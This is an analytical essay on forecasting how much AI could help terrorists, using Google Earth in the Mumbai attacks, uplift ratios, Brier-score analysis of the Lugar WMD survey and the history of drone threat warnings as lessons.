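# Forecasting how much AI will help terrorists: lessons from drones, encryption and online instruction

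## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Terrorists have long used civilian technology for violence. In the Council of Europe's *Report on the emerging patterns of misuse of technology by terrorist actors* (2025), David Wells traces this from dynamite in the nineteenth century to the first tentative experiments with generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) in 2024. Officials and experts warned that many of the technologies in between would soon make attacks far more dangerous, and there are now similar warnings about AI. How much will AI add to what terrorists can do, and how far does experience with earlier technologies help to answer that?

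In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups are short of resources and under pressure, a failed experiment can destroy them, and their old methods work. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of attacks in the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian also warn against assuming that groups won't adapt, since those that invent little can be quick to take up other people's inventions.

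This forecast is very hard to prove wrong, though, because a rise in deaths of either five or fifty percent over ten years would count as cumulative. Answering the question requires more precise terms.

### Adoption and uplift

A dual-use technology is made for ordinary purposes but can also be used for violence, a definition that covers almost everything. After the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, officials reported that the gunmen had used Google Earth, a free service that shows satellite images, and some people called for a ban on it. In *Terrorists May Use Google Earth*, the security writer Bruce Schneier replied that the gunmen had also used boats, worn boots and eaten lunch at restaurants. Calling a technology dual-use means only that terrorists could use it, not that they will or that it would help them.

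Adoption is the use of a technology by terrorists, whether or not it makes them more effective. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a technology than the same attacker could do without it. Investigators can establish adoption from a suspect's laptop or phone, but they can't establish uplift from a search alone, because it depends on what the attacker could have done without the technology.

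The 2008 Mumbai attacks show how much the two can differ. Between 26 and 28 November, ten men trained by Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group, attacked hotels, a café, a railway station and a Jewish centre, and killed about 164 people. There is good evidence of adoption. The city's chief police investigator said that the attackers had studied the city's layout on Google Earth, according to CBS News' *Mumbai Attackers More Tech Savvy Than Cops* (2008). Four years later George Flynn, a lieutenant general in the US Marine Corps, made a much stronger claim, telling a military conference that "all the mission planning was done via Google Earth", according to Millennium Post's *'26/11 plan used Google Earth'* (2012).

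By then a quite different account was on the public record. David Headley, an American who had trained with Lashkar, had pleaded guilty in Chicago to helping plan the attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chicago Resident David Coleman Headley Pleads Guilty* (2010) reports that he admitted making five extended trips to Mumbai between September 2006 and July 2008 and filming possible targets on each, including those the gunmen later attacked. After discussing possible landing sites with his handlers, he also took boat trips around the harbour and entered locations into a GPS device. Without Google Earth, the attackers would still have had Headley's videos, so the uplift from the online map was probably small.

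The evidence supports nothing stronger than "probably." OpenNet Initiative's *Google Earth and the Mumbai Terror Attacks* reports that John Hanke, then the head of Google Earth, said it was impossible to say that any attack would not have taken place without the product. Hanke had an obvious interest in saying so, but the difficulty is real. Nobody can show that the attack would have succeeded without the map either, because it can't be rerun.

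Navigation at sea is a harder case. Oneindia (2008) quoted G. Parthasarathy, a security expert in New Delhi, who said the attack would have been impossible without technology because the gunmen were not sailors and used GPS to get from Karachi to Mumbai. Headley's videos could not have replaced GPS. An experienced pilot might have, but then one more person would have known the plan. So one attack can involve a technology that added little and another that may have added a good deal, and we can't tell which is which from a list of what the attackers carried.

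Four years before the attack, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, worked out a way to tell them apart. In *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) asked whether an attacker would find a public map or image useful, and whether the attacker could get the same information elsewhere. They examined 629 US federal datasets, chosen because they seemed most likely to describe sensitive sites. Fewer than 6 percent looked useful to an attacker, fewer than 1 percent looked both useful and unique, and none was indispensable. Baker and colleagues also reasoned that public maps help mainly with choosing and locating a target. Planning the attack itself takes fresher and finer detail, which they expected attackers to get from other sources, including direct observation of the kind Lashkar sent Headley to do. The percentages describe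 American government data from before Google Earth and do not carry over to Mumbai, but the two questions apply to any technology, including AI.

### Putting a number on uplift

People who test AI systems now try to measure uplift directly, but they define it differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts several usages. A RAND paper defines uplift as any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word for the help that bad actors might get with harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but has applied it to differences between versions of its own models. Those differences are not uplift in the sense defined above, because the comparison involves no human attacker.

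The closest match to that sense is in Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, who want to know how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They express it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI)

The people without AI keep their search engines and reference works, because removing these would lower the baseline and make the AI look better than it is. A ratio of 1 means the AI adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means a fivefold improvement. If people without AI cannot do the task at all, the denominator is zero and the ratio goes to infinity. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same kind of ratio to whole attacks,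 dividing the expected probability of success with AI by the baseline probability.

Ratios can mislead when baselines differ. Suppose a lone amateur's chance of success rises from 1% to 5%, while a trained cell's rises from 40% to 80%. The amateur has an uplift of 5 and the cell an uplift of 2, but the cell gains 40 successes per 100 attempts, ten times the amateur's gain of 4. A forecast needs the baseline and the number of attempts as well as the ratio.

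It also needs some idea of how much uplift matters, which is still loosely defined in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's safety policy, which sets its threshold at "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or tools". The policy relies on trials that compare a group with the model to a group without it, but it does not specify how large a difference counts as material.

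The difference can also be negative. Gilbert Ramsay notes in *'Terrorist' Use of the Internet* (2016) that the CIA and Saudi intelligence had jointly set up what was possibly the forum al-Qaeda's followers trusted most in 2009. Anyone who plotted there would have been better off without a forum.

### Capability gains, early signs and panics

A capability gain is a measurable improvement in what terrorists can do, such as more successful, deadlier or better concealed attacks. Uplift does not guarantee a capability gain, because police and intelligence services also adopt new technology, and if they improve as much as the terrorists do, outcomes stay the same. Ramsay judges that terrorists online are, at best, "running faster to stay in the same place".

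Ramsay also complained that researchers had made very few systematic comparisons between cases with and without the internet, and offered some informal ones. Al-Qaeda occasionally used email and web searches in hijacking four aircraft at once in 2001, but the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine had done much the same in 1970 with neither. The Lord's Resistance Army, a central African rebel group, became notoriously lethal, apparently without ever registering a website. These cases are hand-picked, and a rural insurgency is a poor guide to what a cell in a European city might gain from the internet. But they show that terrorists could be very violent without it, so a deadly group's use of a technology is weak evidence that the technology made it deadly.

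An early sign is something people can observe, before the outcome is known, that may indicate a coming capability gain. For drones in Europe, the Council of Europe report suggests some candidates, including cheaper drones, wider availability of instructions and a high-profile drone attack elsewhere. A candidate is reliable only if it has usually appeared before real gains and has rarely appeared without a gain following.

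A technology panic is a period in which public alarm about a technology's misuse exceeds what the evidence supports. The psychologist Amy Orben, in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), uses the phrase for recurring concern about things like novels, radios and smartphones, and argues that the research it prompts is often inefficient and ineffective. People often look back on old panics with amusement, which can mislead forecasters, because an alarm can exceed the evidence available at the time and still turn out to be right. Only the outcome settles whether an alarm was a panic, so anyone who calls it one earlier is making a forecast.

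### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in the hands

Much of the disagreement about AI concerns the kind of knowledge it can pass on. Written knowledge can be set down in a manual. Tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice or from a teacher that written instructions do not fully convey. A bread recipe, for example, gives the quantities and times, but a beginner's first few loaves often fail anyway. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) uses the Greek words *techne* for abstract technical knowledge and *mētis* for practical, experiential knowledge. He argues that the internet lets militants share a good deal of *techne* but is not much use for spreading *mētis*, which makes it a poor replacement for a training camp.

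Terrorist groups cannot easily buy the capabilities they lack. Al-Qaeda recruited scientists and built laboratories in a long pursuit of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the effort failed, according to the Council of Europe report.

Unlike a manual, a chatbot can respond to an account of what went wrong and suggest what to try next, which is part of what a teacher does. The CSIS brief accepts that AI may speed up learning in this way, but still counts tacit knowledge, laboratory facilities and access to materials among the major constraints on biological attacks. How much of a teacher's work a chatbot can take over is an empirical question, and Kenney's conclusion cannot answer it because it concerns the internet of 2010.

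### Why groups and lone actors need separate forecasts

An organised group has members, money and often territory. A lone actor plans and attacks without direct help from such a group. A forecast that averaged the two would be accurate for neither. At the height of its drone programme, the Islamic State reportedly carried out more than a hundred drone attacks in Iraq in one month. In Europe, where lone actors and small cells predominate, terrorists had still not adopted drones by the time of the Council of Europe report in August 2025, despite repeated official warnings. This is partly because a hierarchical group can support years of development, while someone who pays for an attack themselves has cheaper options and may fear that buying parts or practising flights will attract the police.

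AI could instead help lone attackers more than organized groups. A chatbot is cheap and needs no workshop, and people with no comrades to consult have the most to gain from advice. Lashkar could send a man to Mumbai five times, whereas a lone attacker may have little beyond what is online. The CSIS brief accordingly predicts a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors, but says AI probably cannot supply the trust, coordination and experience that advanced operations require. Because lone actors start from a low baseline, however, even a large ratio may add few successful attacks, as the arithmetic above shows.

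### Why drones, encryption and online instruction

Drones give an attacker a physical tool, encryption conceals messages by scrambling them so that only the intended recipient can read them, and online instruction provides knowledge. AI may serve all three purposes. The CSIS brief discusses its use in drones, in securing communications and in advising inexperienced attackers. All three earlier technologies are civilian ones that became widely available, as AI has, and the warnings about them are old enough to compare with what happened. A forecaster can therefore compare each use of AI with its nearest precedent instead of choosing a single analogy for all of AI.

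The earlier technologies are an imperfect match for AI. Byman and Subrahmanian expect much of AI's effect to be in propaganda, recruitment and disinformation, and we can learn little about these from the history of drones. AI models also change much faster than the earlier technologies did, so evidence about one year's models may not hold for the next year's.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm is a warning with no matching outcome. A miss is an outcome that forecasters dismissed or did not warn of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem these errors pose for governments an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected.

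Both errors can harm people. A false alarm diverts scarce attention from other threats and can take useful things away from people who did no harm. Fishermen, boaters and emergency planners also used the maps that worried American officials after 2001. A miss can lead to deaths that preparation would have prevented. The Council of Europe report suggests that the Islamic State's early mastery of the internet surprised the authorities, and that the memory of this has made counter-terrorism professionals reluctant to underestimate whatever comes next.

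Which error is worse depends on the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a miss is worse, where a miss means a safety test overlooks a model capable of helping someone past a catastrophic threshold. Schneier argues that terrorist attacks are so rare that denying everyone a communications technology is almost always a bad trade. Both can be right, because the probability needed to justify a precaution depends on the stakes. If a precaution causes a loss of C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss it would prevent is greater than C ÷ L. If L is a thousand times C, a probability above 0.1 percent is enough, but if L is only twice C, the probability has to exceed 50 percent. This calculation already includes the stakes, so a forecaster who also raises the probability because a miss would be terrible, or lowers it because the last alarm looked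 foolish, counts them twice.

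## Turning a warning into a forecast that can be scored

To decide whether a precaution is worth taking, we need to know how probable the threat is, and most warnings about terrorism don't give a probability. *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism* (Forest, 2012) points to dozens of high-profile books and reports whose authors thought a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction (WMD: a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon) was virtually certain "at some point in our lifetime". Nobody can prove that prediction wrong until the people who heard it have died.

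### Rewriting a warning

A forecast can be scored if two people who disagree about the danger would still agree, on the closing date, whether the event had happened. It needs to specify the actor, the technology, what the technology does for the actor, the threshold of harm, the place, the date and the probability.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, has published a warning that lacks most of them. ODNI's *The Future of Terrorism* includes the judgement that AI "may offer opportunities" for terrorists to carry out high-profile attacks. "May" fits a probability of 1 percent as well as one of 90 percent, and an attack can be high-profile without killing anyone. Even if no such attack ever came, the opportunity might still have existed. Here is one way to rewrite it:

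> There is a 5 percent probability that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, a lone actor in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States will kill at least ten people in an attack for which the attacker obtained planning advice from a general-purpose AI chatbot.

The 5 percent is a placeholder, not an estimate. The forecaster should also say who decides whether the forecast came true. A court judgment or an official inquiry could establish where the attacker got advice. Since trials are slow, it would be sensible to allow another two years for the evidence to come out.

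Loose definitions can ruin a forecast that looks precise. The Millennium Project's *SIMAD and Lone Wolf Terrorism* lists firearms, homemade bombs, computers, poisons and biological agents among the weapons of lone attackers. An ordinary shooting would therefore fulfil a forecast of "a lone wolf attack by 2030", even if the forecaster had a homemade virus in mind. The threshold of ten deaths is arbitrary, but readers can check whether an attack meets it, which they can't do with "major" or "catastrophic".

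Narrowing a warning also loses some of its meaning, and an official who was worried about AI-guided drones could fairly object that the forecast above is not the one they made. It is better to turn a broad warning into several questions and ask whoever gave it which ones they accept. Even then, the questions may all concern the wrong technology, and making them more precise would not fix that. RAND's *Can We Predict Where Terrorists Will Strike Next?* (2017) recalls that analysts once worried about surface-to-air missiles, which terrorists have rarely used, and failed to anticipate the internet.

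### A ladder of outcomes

The rewritten forecast comes true even if the chatbot's advice was useless. It concerns use, and many people who read the original warning would have had something worse in mind. So the forecaster also has to say which of these outcomes the forecast is about:

1. **Interest.** Terrorists discuss the technology, look it up or try to buy it.
2. **Use.** They use it to prepare or carry out an attack. This is adoption.
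3. **Better performance.** They do some task faster, more cheaply, more reliably or with less risk of discovery than they would have without it. Uplift starts here.
4. **An attack that would otherwise have failed.** The technology made the difference between success and failure.
5. **More deaths overall.** Terrorism as a whole kills more people than it would have without the technology.

In the Mumbai attacks, Google Earth certainly reached the second rung and may have reached the third. GPS at sea may have reached the fourth. Whether either reached the fifth depends on what Lashkar-e-Taiba would have done without it. A group that cannot land gunmen by boat might send them by train, so even a striking new method may not change the death toll.

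Each of the first four rungs requires the one before it, so it cannot be more probable than the one before. An AI-dependent attack, for example, cannot be more likely than an AI-assisted one. Deaths can rise even if the fourth rung is not reached, though, because attacks that would have succeeded anyway may kill more people.

Evidence is scarcer for the higher rungs. A seized phone can establish use but not uplift, and the fourth rung requires a judgement about an attack that never happened. Courts seldom need to make that judgement, because a defendant is just as guilty if a library book would have served just as well. A practical answer is to write two forecasts for each warning, one about use, which investigators can settle, and one about the outcome people fear.

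### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

The usual starting point for the probability is a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The records are good for common kinds of attack. The Global Terrorism Database, compiled by a University of Maryland consortium, documents more than 200,000 incidents since 1970, according to IEEE's *Terrorism Forecasting*.

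Rare events are more awkward. Between August 1945 and 2005 nobody attacked anyone with a nuclear weapon, so six decades in a row had passed without an attack. Zero out of six does not make the risk zero. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary decade with an attack and one without:

(0 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2) = 12.5 percent for the next decade

The rule does not account for changes in technology or politics, so a forecaster with good evidence about either should move away from 12.5 percent. Others can then see the size of the adjustment and ask what justifies it.

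Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30 in every 100 events that they rate at 30 percent occur. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so one outcome can't show that a single forecast was badly calibrated unless the forecaster said 0 or 100 percent and was wrong.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts:

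Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The chatbot forecast would score 0.0025 if no such attack happened and 0.9025 if one did. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so exaggerating makes their expected score worse.

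For rare catastrophes, however, the score barely distinguishes a good forecast from a bad one. If the true probability is 1 percent, a forecaster who says 1 percent can expect a score of 0.0099, and one who says the event is impossible can expect 0.0100. The scores are almost identical, but the first forecast would justify a precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent, while the second would not. For such events, the comparison with the base rate and the reasons for departing from it matter more than the score.

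### Scoring the Lugar survey

Few official warnings about terrorism contain enough numbers to score. One exception is *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), which reported 85 experts' views on the risk of WMD attacks over the next five and ten years. Richard Lugar, an American senator who had helped create a programme to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, sent out 132 questionnaires in late 2004 and early 2005. He excluded officials then serving in the administration and stressed that the survey was not a scientific poll.

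Nearly two decades later, researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory went back to the survey. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that none of the attacks in question had occurred since 2005. With every outcome at zero, the Brier score is simply the square of the forecast:

| Attack within ten years | Mean estimate | Median estimate | Brier score of mean | Brier score of median |
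|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 29.2% | 20% | 0.085 | 0.040 |
| Biological | 32.6% | 20% | 0.106 | 0.040 |
| Chemical | 30.5% | 15% | 0.093 | 0.023 |
| Radiological | 39.8% | 40% | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Average | | | 0.111 | 0.066 |

Both averages beat the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would score, but any forecast below 50 percent does that when the event doesn't happen. On the nuclear question, the 12.5 percent base rate would have scored 0.016, about a fifth of the score for the experts' mean. The median answer was 20 percent, below the mean, so at least half of the respondents scored better than the mean estimate. The average of their individual scores was still worse than the mean estimate's score, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Four people put the ten-year risk of a nuclear attack at 100 percent and so scored 1, the worst possible, while only one put it at zero.

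These scores depend on small differences in wording. The nuclear question was about "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world", so an attack by a state would have counted, although 79 percent of respondents thought terrorists were more likely than states to carry one out. The other three questions covered only terrorist attacks. The biological and chemical questions required a "major" attack with "numerous fatalities", and the radiological question required a dirty bomb (a device that scatters radioactive material) to affect "a major portion of a city".

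In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus, and Western governments held the Syrian government responsible. The attack falls within the ten years but does not count, because Lugar used the word "terrorist" in the chemical question. If he had left that word out, as he did for nuclear attacks, the chemical outcome would be 1 and the average score of the mean estimates would rise from 0.111 to 0.208. The Islamic State's attacks with mustard gas, which ODNI mentions, were clearly terrorism. Whether they count depends on how many deaths are "numerous", which Lugar did not specify.

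The most quotable figures in the survey are the hardest to score. Lugar wrote that the answers suggested a combined risk of a WMD attack "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce either number from the means or medians. They suggest that someone may have read them off the charts, where the answers thin out above those levels. There is another possibility. If the four ten-year risks were independent, the medians would give

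1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60) = 67 percent

and the same sum for five years gives 48 percent. Rounded up, these are Lugar's figures. But he himself warned against this calculation, because the risks are not independent. A group able to get one such weapon might well be able to get another, in which case the combined risk is lower than 67 percent. The medians alone only confine it to somewhere between 40 percent, if every other attack would happen only alongside a radiological one, and 95 percent, if no two could happen together.

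Treated as a plain 70 percent, the ten-year forecast scores 0.49 if only a terrorist attack counts. That is nearly twice the 0.25 that a coin flip would score, and lower is better. But Lugar wrote "a WMD attack" and did not mention terrorists. If any WMD attack counts, the Damascus attack fulfills the forecast and the score improves to 0.09. When a warning has two fair readings, the forecaster should publish a score for each.

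### What the re-analysis can and cannot prove

Booker and colleagues judge the experts' predictive record to be poor, partly on the basis of a Poisson model, a standard way of estimating how often rare events occur. They treat the mean five-year estimate for each weapon as the rate of attacks and calculate the probability of three five-year periods without an attack. The probabilities range from 44 percent for radiological attacks to 61 percent for nuclear ones, which they liken to flipping a coin. But a forecast that assigned a 61 percent chance to what actually happened has hardly failed. They also compare these results with the share of respondents who answered exactly zero, which was 5 percent or less on every question. This comparison seems too harsh, since someone who estimates a 5 percent chance of an attack and then sees none has not made an error.

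Their calculations for individual answers are more informative. If the risk had been around 55 percent in each five-year period, the chance of three quiet periods in a row would have been 9 percent. At 5 percent per period, it would have been 86 percent. The quiet years are therefore strong evidence against the most alarmed respondents' estimates but very weak evidence against those of the least alarmed.

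The group as a whole could still have been well calibrated. Suppose its four mean estimates for ten years were exactly right. A decade without any of the attacks would then have had a 20 percent chance if the risks were independent, and a 60 percent chance if they were as closely linked as the estimates allow. Neither chance is low enough to rule out good calibration. Having 85 respondents does not help, because they all judged the same four events in one run of history. If a forecaster gives 30 percent to each of a series of independent events, nine in a row must fail to happen before the chance of such a run falls below 5 percent. Four linked questions provide much less evidence than that.

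Michael Krepon, an arms control expert who had filled in the questionnaire, made this mistake in December 2009. He wrote in *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that 2010 would have to be very gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid, though he admitted to being lousy at statistics. The median estimate for a nuclear attack within five years was 10 percent, so those who gave it thought five years without an attack was nine times as likely as an attack.

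There are better reasons to distrust the numbers. Booker and colleagues found that about 12 percent of all responses fell between 50 and 59 percent, compared with roughly 4 percent in each of the bands on either side. Many respondents probably wrote 50, and people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. The median for a chemical attack was 15 percent over both five and ten years, which would imply that the second five years added no risk. The type of weapon and the time span together explained only 8 percent of the variation in answers. Almost everyone answered almost every question, though Booker and colleagues point out that nobody is an expert on all of them. They also caution against drawing conclusions about experts in general, because Lugar and his staff chose the respondents.

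### Sixty other forecasts

A broader test would need many forecasts by many people. In *Forecasting the Unpredictable* (2012), the terrorism scholar Edwin Bakker sorted and summarised more than sixty publications on the future of terrorism, written between 2000 and 2012 by academics, think tanks and government agencies. He asked whether people had become any better at predicting which developments and groups would become threats.

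Bakker (2012), in *Forecasting Terrorism*, concluded that the record of terrorism forecasts "has not been good", above all on major changes in how terrorists attack. The leading example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. He blamed a lack of method and theory. Without a theory of why terrorists change their methods, forecasters can only extend current trends, and he found that most forecasts described the present better than the future.

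This is a reader's judgement of a body of writing, and it cannot replace a set of scores. Only forecasts from the first two years of his period could have anticipated the September 2001 attacks, and in 2012 it was too early to judge a 2010 forecast about 2020. Still, the complaint about describing the present suggests a useful test of a forecaster's skill, which is to compare the forecast with a prediction that next year will look like this one. The no-change prediction will do well in most years, so a forecast about a new technology is valuable only if it does better in the years when something changes.

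### What distorts a score

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. If officials hear that terrorists may steal nuclear material, and they prevent an attack by locking it up, the forecaster gets a bad score even though the warning helped. Defenders of a warning that didn't come true often say that it prevented the attack, and sometimes they are right. A reviewer can test this claim by identifying the protective measure, showing that the warning led to it, and looking for attempts that it stopped. Comparison with places that went without the measure is also useful, because deterred attackers make no attempt that a reviewer could find.

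The Lugar survey fails this check. By 2005 the senator's programme had already helped to destroy 6,624 nuclear warheads, but the experts knew that when they answered and should have allowed for it. Booker and colleagues found little direct evidence that the survey itself had changed anyone's mind or shaped policy. Prevention is also not the only reason such attacks stayed rare, because they are very hard to carry out. *WMD Terrorism* criticises people who imagine terrorists as film villains for overlooking the hurdles. The problem is easier to avoid in new forecasts, because the forecaster can give one probability for the case where governments act and another for the case where they don't, then score only the one whose condition is met.

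Secrecy works in the opposite direction, because it hides events that did happen. An attacker can wipe a phone, and an intelligence service may keep a foiled plot classified for decades. Undetected cases matter most on the lower rungs of the ladder, since nobody can conceal a nuclear explosion. If investigators learn of only three in ten uses of a technology, six known cases imply about twenty real ones. A forecaster should state the detection rate in advance, even if it is a guess, and revisit the score when court files or archives become public. Where evidence is missing, the forecaster should record the result as "unresolved" rather than zero.

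Hindsight affects which warnings people remember. In the early 1980s, the analyst who wrote the RAND article suggested that terrorists might fly hijacked airliners into large buildings. He says this took no prescience, though after 2001 it could pass for a remarkable prediction. It was one of many scenarios that analysts devise to avoid failures of imagination, and he notes that people often mistake such scenarios for forecasts. A selective collection of them can make analysts look either prophetic or panicked, depending on whether someone picks the scenarios that came true or the absurd ones.

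To limit hindsight bias, a forecaster can choose the sources and dates before looking at outcomes, then score every warning in them, including the dull ones. This still leaves out changes in terrorist methods that nobody predicted. To find those, the forecaster has to start with the changes that occurred and search earlier sources for anyone who expected them. Even the choice of drones and encryption as test cases partly reflects hindsight, since both stayed in the news while other feared technologies dropped out of it.

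Warnings often come from people who were already worried, and some people gain from the alarm. Among Lugar's experts, almost four-fifths thought that their country spent too little on stopping the spread of these weapons, and none thought that it spent too much. Krepon quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who explains that pessimists dominate the field because the people interested in the question are those "inclined to be worried about it". This selection can happen without any dishonesty, but money and attention can add to the pessimism. According to Booker and colleagues, Lugar's staff emphasised the percentages because they expected these to get the most press coverage, although the organisers considered the written answers more informative. Agencies can use a threat to defend a budget, and companies that sell protection profit from fear. The maker of the suspect technology usually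 has an interest in playing down the threat, as Google had with Google Earth after the Mumbai attacks.

None of this makes a forecast wrong. An interested party may know the most, and discounting everyone with an interest would leave few people to ask. It is better to record each forecaster's interest beside the forecast, put the same question to people with different interests, and score the groups separately. If the police and the manufacturer give similar probabilities, their motives hardly matter. *Future Terrorism and Counter-Terrorism Trends*, from ICCT, a research centre in The Hague, describes a related 2012 project, based on Bakker's review, that sought the views of people outside the counter-terrorism community.

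Alarm can also grow through repetition. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a belief more plausible as they hear it more often, and so repeat it more. Some people join in because they take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, while others hide their doubts to stay socially acceptable. Activists, whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs", may start a cascade on purpose to advance their agendas. The theory was about risks from production, consumption and the environment, but the mechanism isn't specific to those risks. A cascade can also do good if the danger is real and people had ignored it.

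Documents that cited the Lugar survey often left out its caveats. Booker and colleagues traced 119 such documents and classed 105 as uncritical, including 15 that expressed some doubt but used the figures anyway. Only 14 of the 94 documents that quoted specific values mentioned how widely the answers varied. This falls short of a full cascade, since citations fell to one in 2021 and none in 2022, and Booker and colleagues think the survey mostly reinforced what people already believed. But a forecaster who treated those documents as separate evidence would have counted the same survey about a hundred times.

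Forecasters can trace each warning back to its original evidence and count the independent sources. If ten officials repeat a figure from the same survey, that is still one estimate. Kuran and Sunstein proposed a public database of scientific information on risks, so that people would depend less on popular perceptions. A public register of terrorism warnings that recorded the evidence for each one and what happened afterwards could do the same for forecasters.

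## Drones: warnings compared with use

Forecasts about drones are easier to check than forecasts about encryption or online instruction, because forecasters began publishing warnings in the early 2000s, attackers often release video, and several organisations now count incidents. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Early forecasters used the word, or the technical term "unmanned aerial vehicle", for everything from model aeroplanes to cruise missiles, so a forecast about terrorist drones could come true because attackers used a machine the forecaster had hardly considered.

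### What the early forecasters expected

Some of the earliest warnings were only scenarios. *Remotely Piloted Innovation* (Rassler, 2016), a history of terrorist drones written for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, recounts one from 1994. Sam Nunn, then chair of the US Senate's Armed Services Committee, imagined terrorists flying a small drone loaded with anthrax into the Capitol during the president's State of the Union address.

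Researchers made more definite assessments after the attacks of September 2001. RAND's *Future Air and Missile Threats* (2002) looked ahead to 2025 and said that terrorists might obtain crude cruise missiles based on drones and threaten airports and cities. That year, Christopher Bolkcom of the Congressional Research Service gave a Senate committee seven reasons why such weapons might appeal to terrorists, including low cost, accuracy and a good chance of getting past air defences.

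In *Unmanned Air Vehicles as Terror Weapons* (2005), the missile specialist Dennis Gormley examined two ways a group like al-Qaeda might attack the United States. He was fairly calm about one of them, a converted anti-ship missile launched from a freighter. Iraqi engineers had expected a similar conversion to take three to five years, so a small group would need a state to do most of the work. He worried more about a kit-built light aircraft converted to fly without a pilot, which could carry 150 to 300 pounds of explosives or a biological agent. Even that conversion would take at least two years and some outside help. He called it a "low-probability, but high-consequence threat, at present" and warned that the probability could rise because new firms were selling the necessary parts and services.

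Gormley was calm largely because he thought building a working cruise missile required tacit knowledge. When a New Zealand engineer announced that he could build one in his garage for under $5,000, Gormley replied that buying the parts is much easier than making them work together reliably. He saw little threat from model aircraft because they could lift only a few pounds.

Eugene Miasnikov, an arms control researcher in Moscow, took small aircraft more seriously. Miasnikov (2004), in *Threat of Terrorism Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, acknowledged that nobody had yet reported a terrorist attack with a drone, but concluded that the threat existed and would grow, perhaps more in Russia than in the United States. He thought that a load of a few kilograms could do substantial damage. Miasnikov (2011), in *The Threat of the Use of Small UAVs by Terrorists*, conceded that the few known attempts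 had failed and that drones were not a top priority, but still expected the threat to grow. He said the most likely weapon was a model aircraft and the most likely target was a crowd. He argued that a bomb delivered by drone could hurt more people than the same bomb worn by a suicide bomber, and cited a simulation in which an anthrax attack from the air infected 1.5 million people.

His warning had at least one practical effect. In July 2008, a regional branch of Russia's interior ministry cited the report in an order telling police to work with model aircraft clubs and look out for suspects. Miasnikov learned of the order only because hobbyists posted a copy online, and he did not know whether it had prevented anything or done harm.

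### The sceptics, and what they pictured

In May 2006 a news article described remote-controlled planes as "virtually unstoppable" and quoted a model shop owner who thought nothing could be done once terrorists had them. In *The Ultimate Terrorist Threat*, Schneier (2006) mocked it as a "movie-plot threat". When a reader objected, he answered that the attack was obviously practical and that he had dismissed only the hype. Some readers went further. One who had built and flown remote-controlled aircraft argued that a car bomb would always be better for killing at random and a sniper for killing a particular person.

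In 2008, Brian Jackson and colleagues at RAND made that comparison systematically in a study of drones and cruise missiles as threats to the US homeland. According to Rassler's summary, they found that these weapons had real benefits for an attacker, such as the ability to cross borders and perimeter defences, but no major advantage over guns and bombs against similar targets. They called drones a "niche threat" that terrorists would try occasionally without giving up simpler methods. SpaceNews reported that they advised spending money on law enforcement and on controlling the spread of the technology, because defences at the point of attack would protect only small areas. Jackson and his colleagues also noted that Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, surprised both Israeli and American intelligence in July 2006 by hitting an Israeli ship with a cruise missile. A later RAND study found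 armed drones "rarely transformative", according to Shephard Media's *Threat of armed UAV proliferation questioned*.

The terrorism analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross later admitted that many analysts, including himself, had "brushed aside early concerns" about the spread of drones. They had imagined that terrorists would use drones as the United States did, and that superior American air power would destroy them. The Islamic State adapted small consumer drones instead of trying to copy the Predator, a large American military drone.

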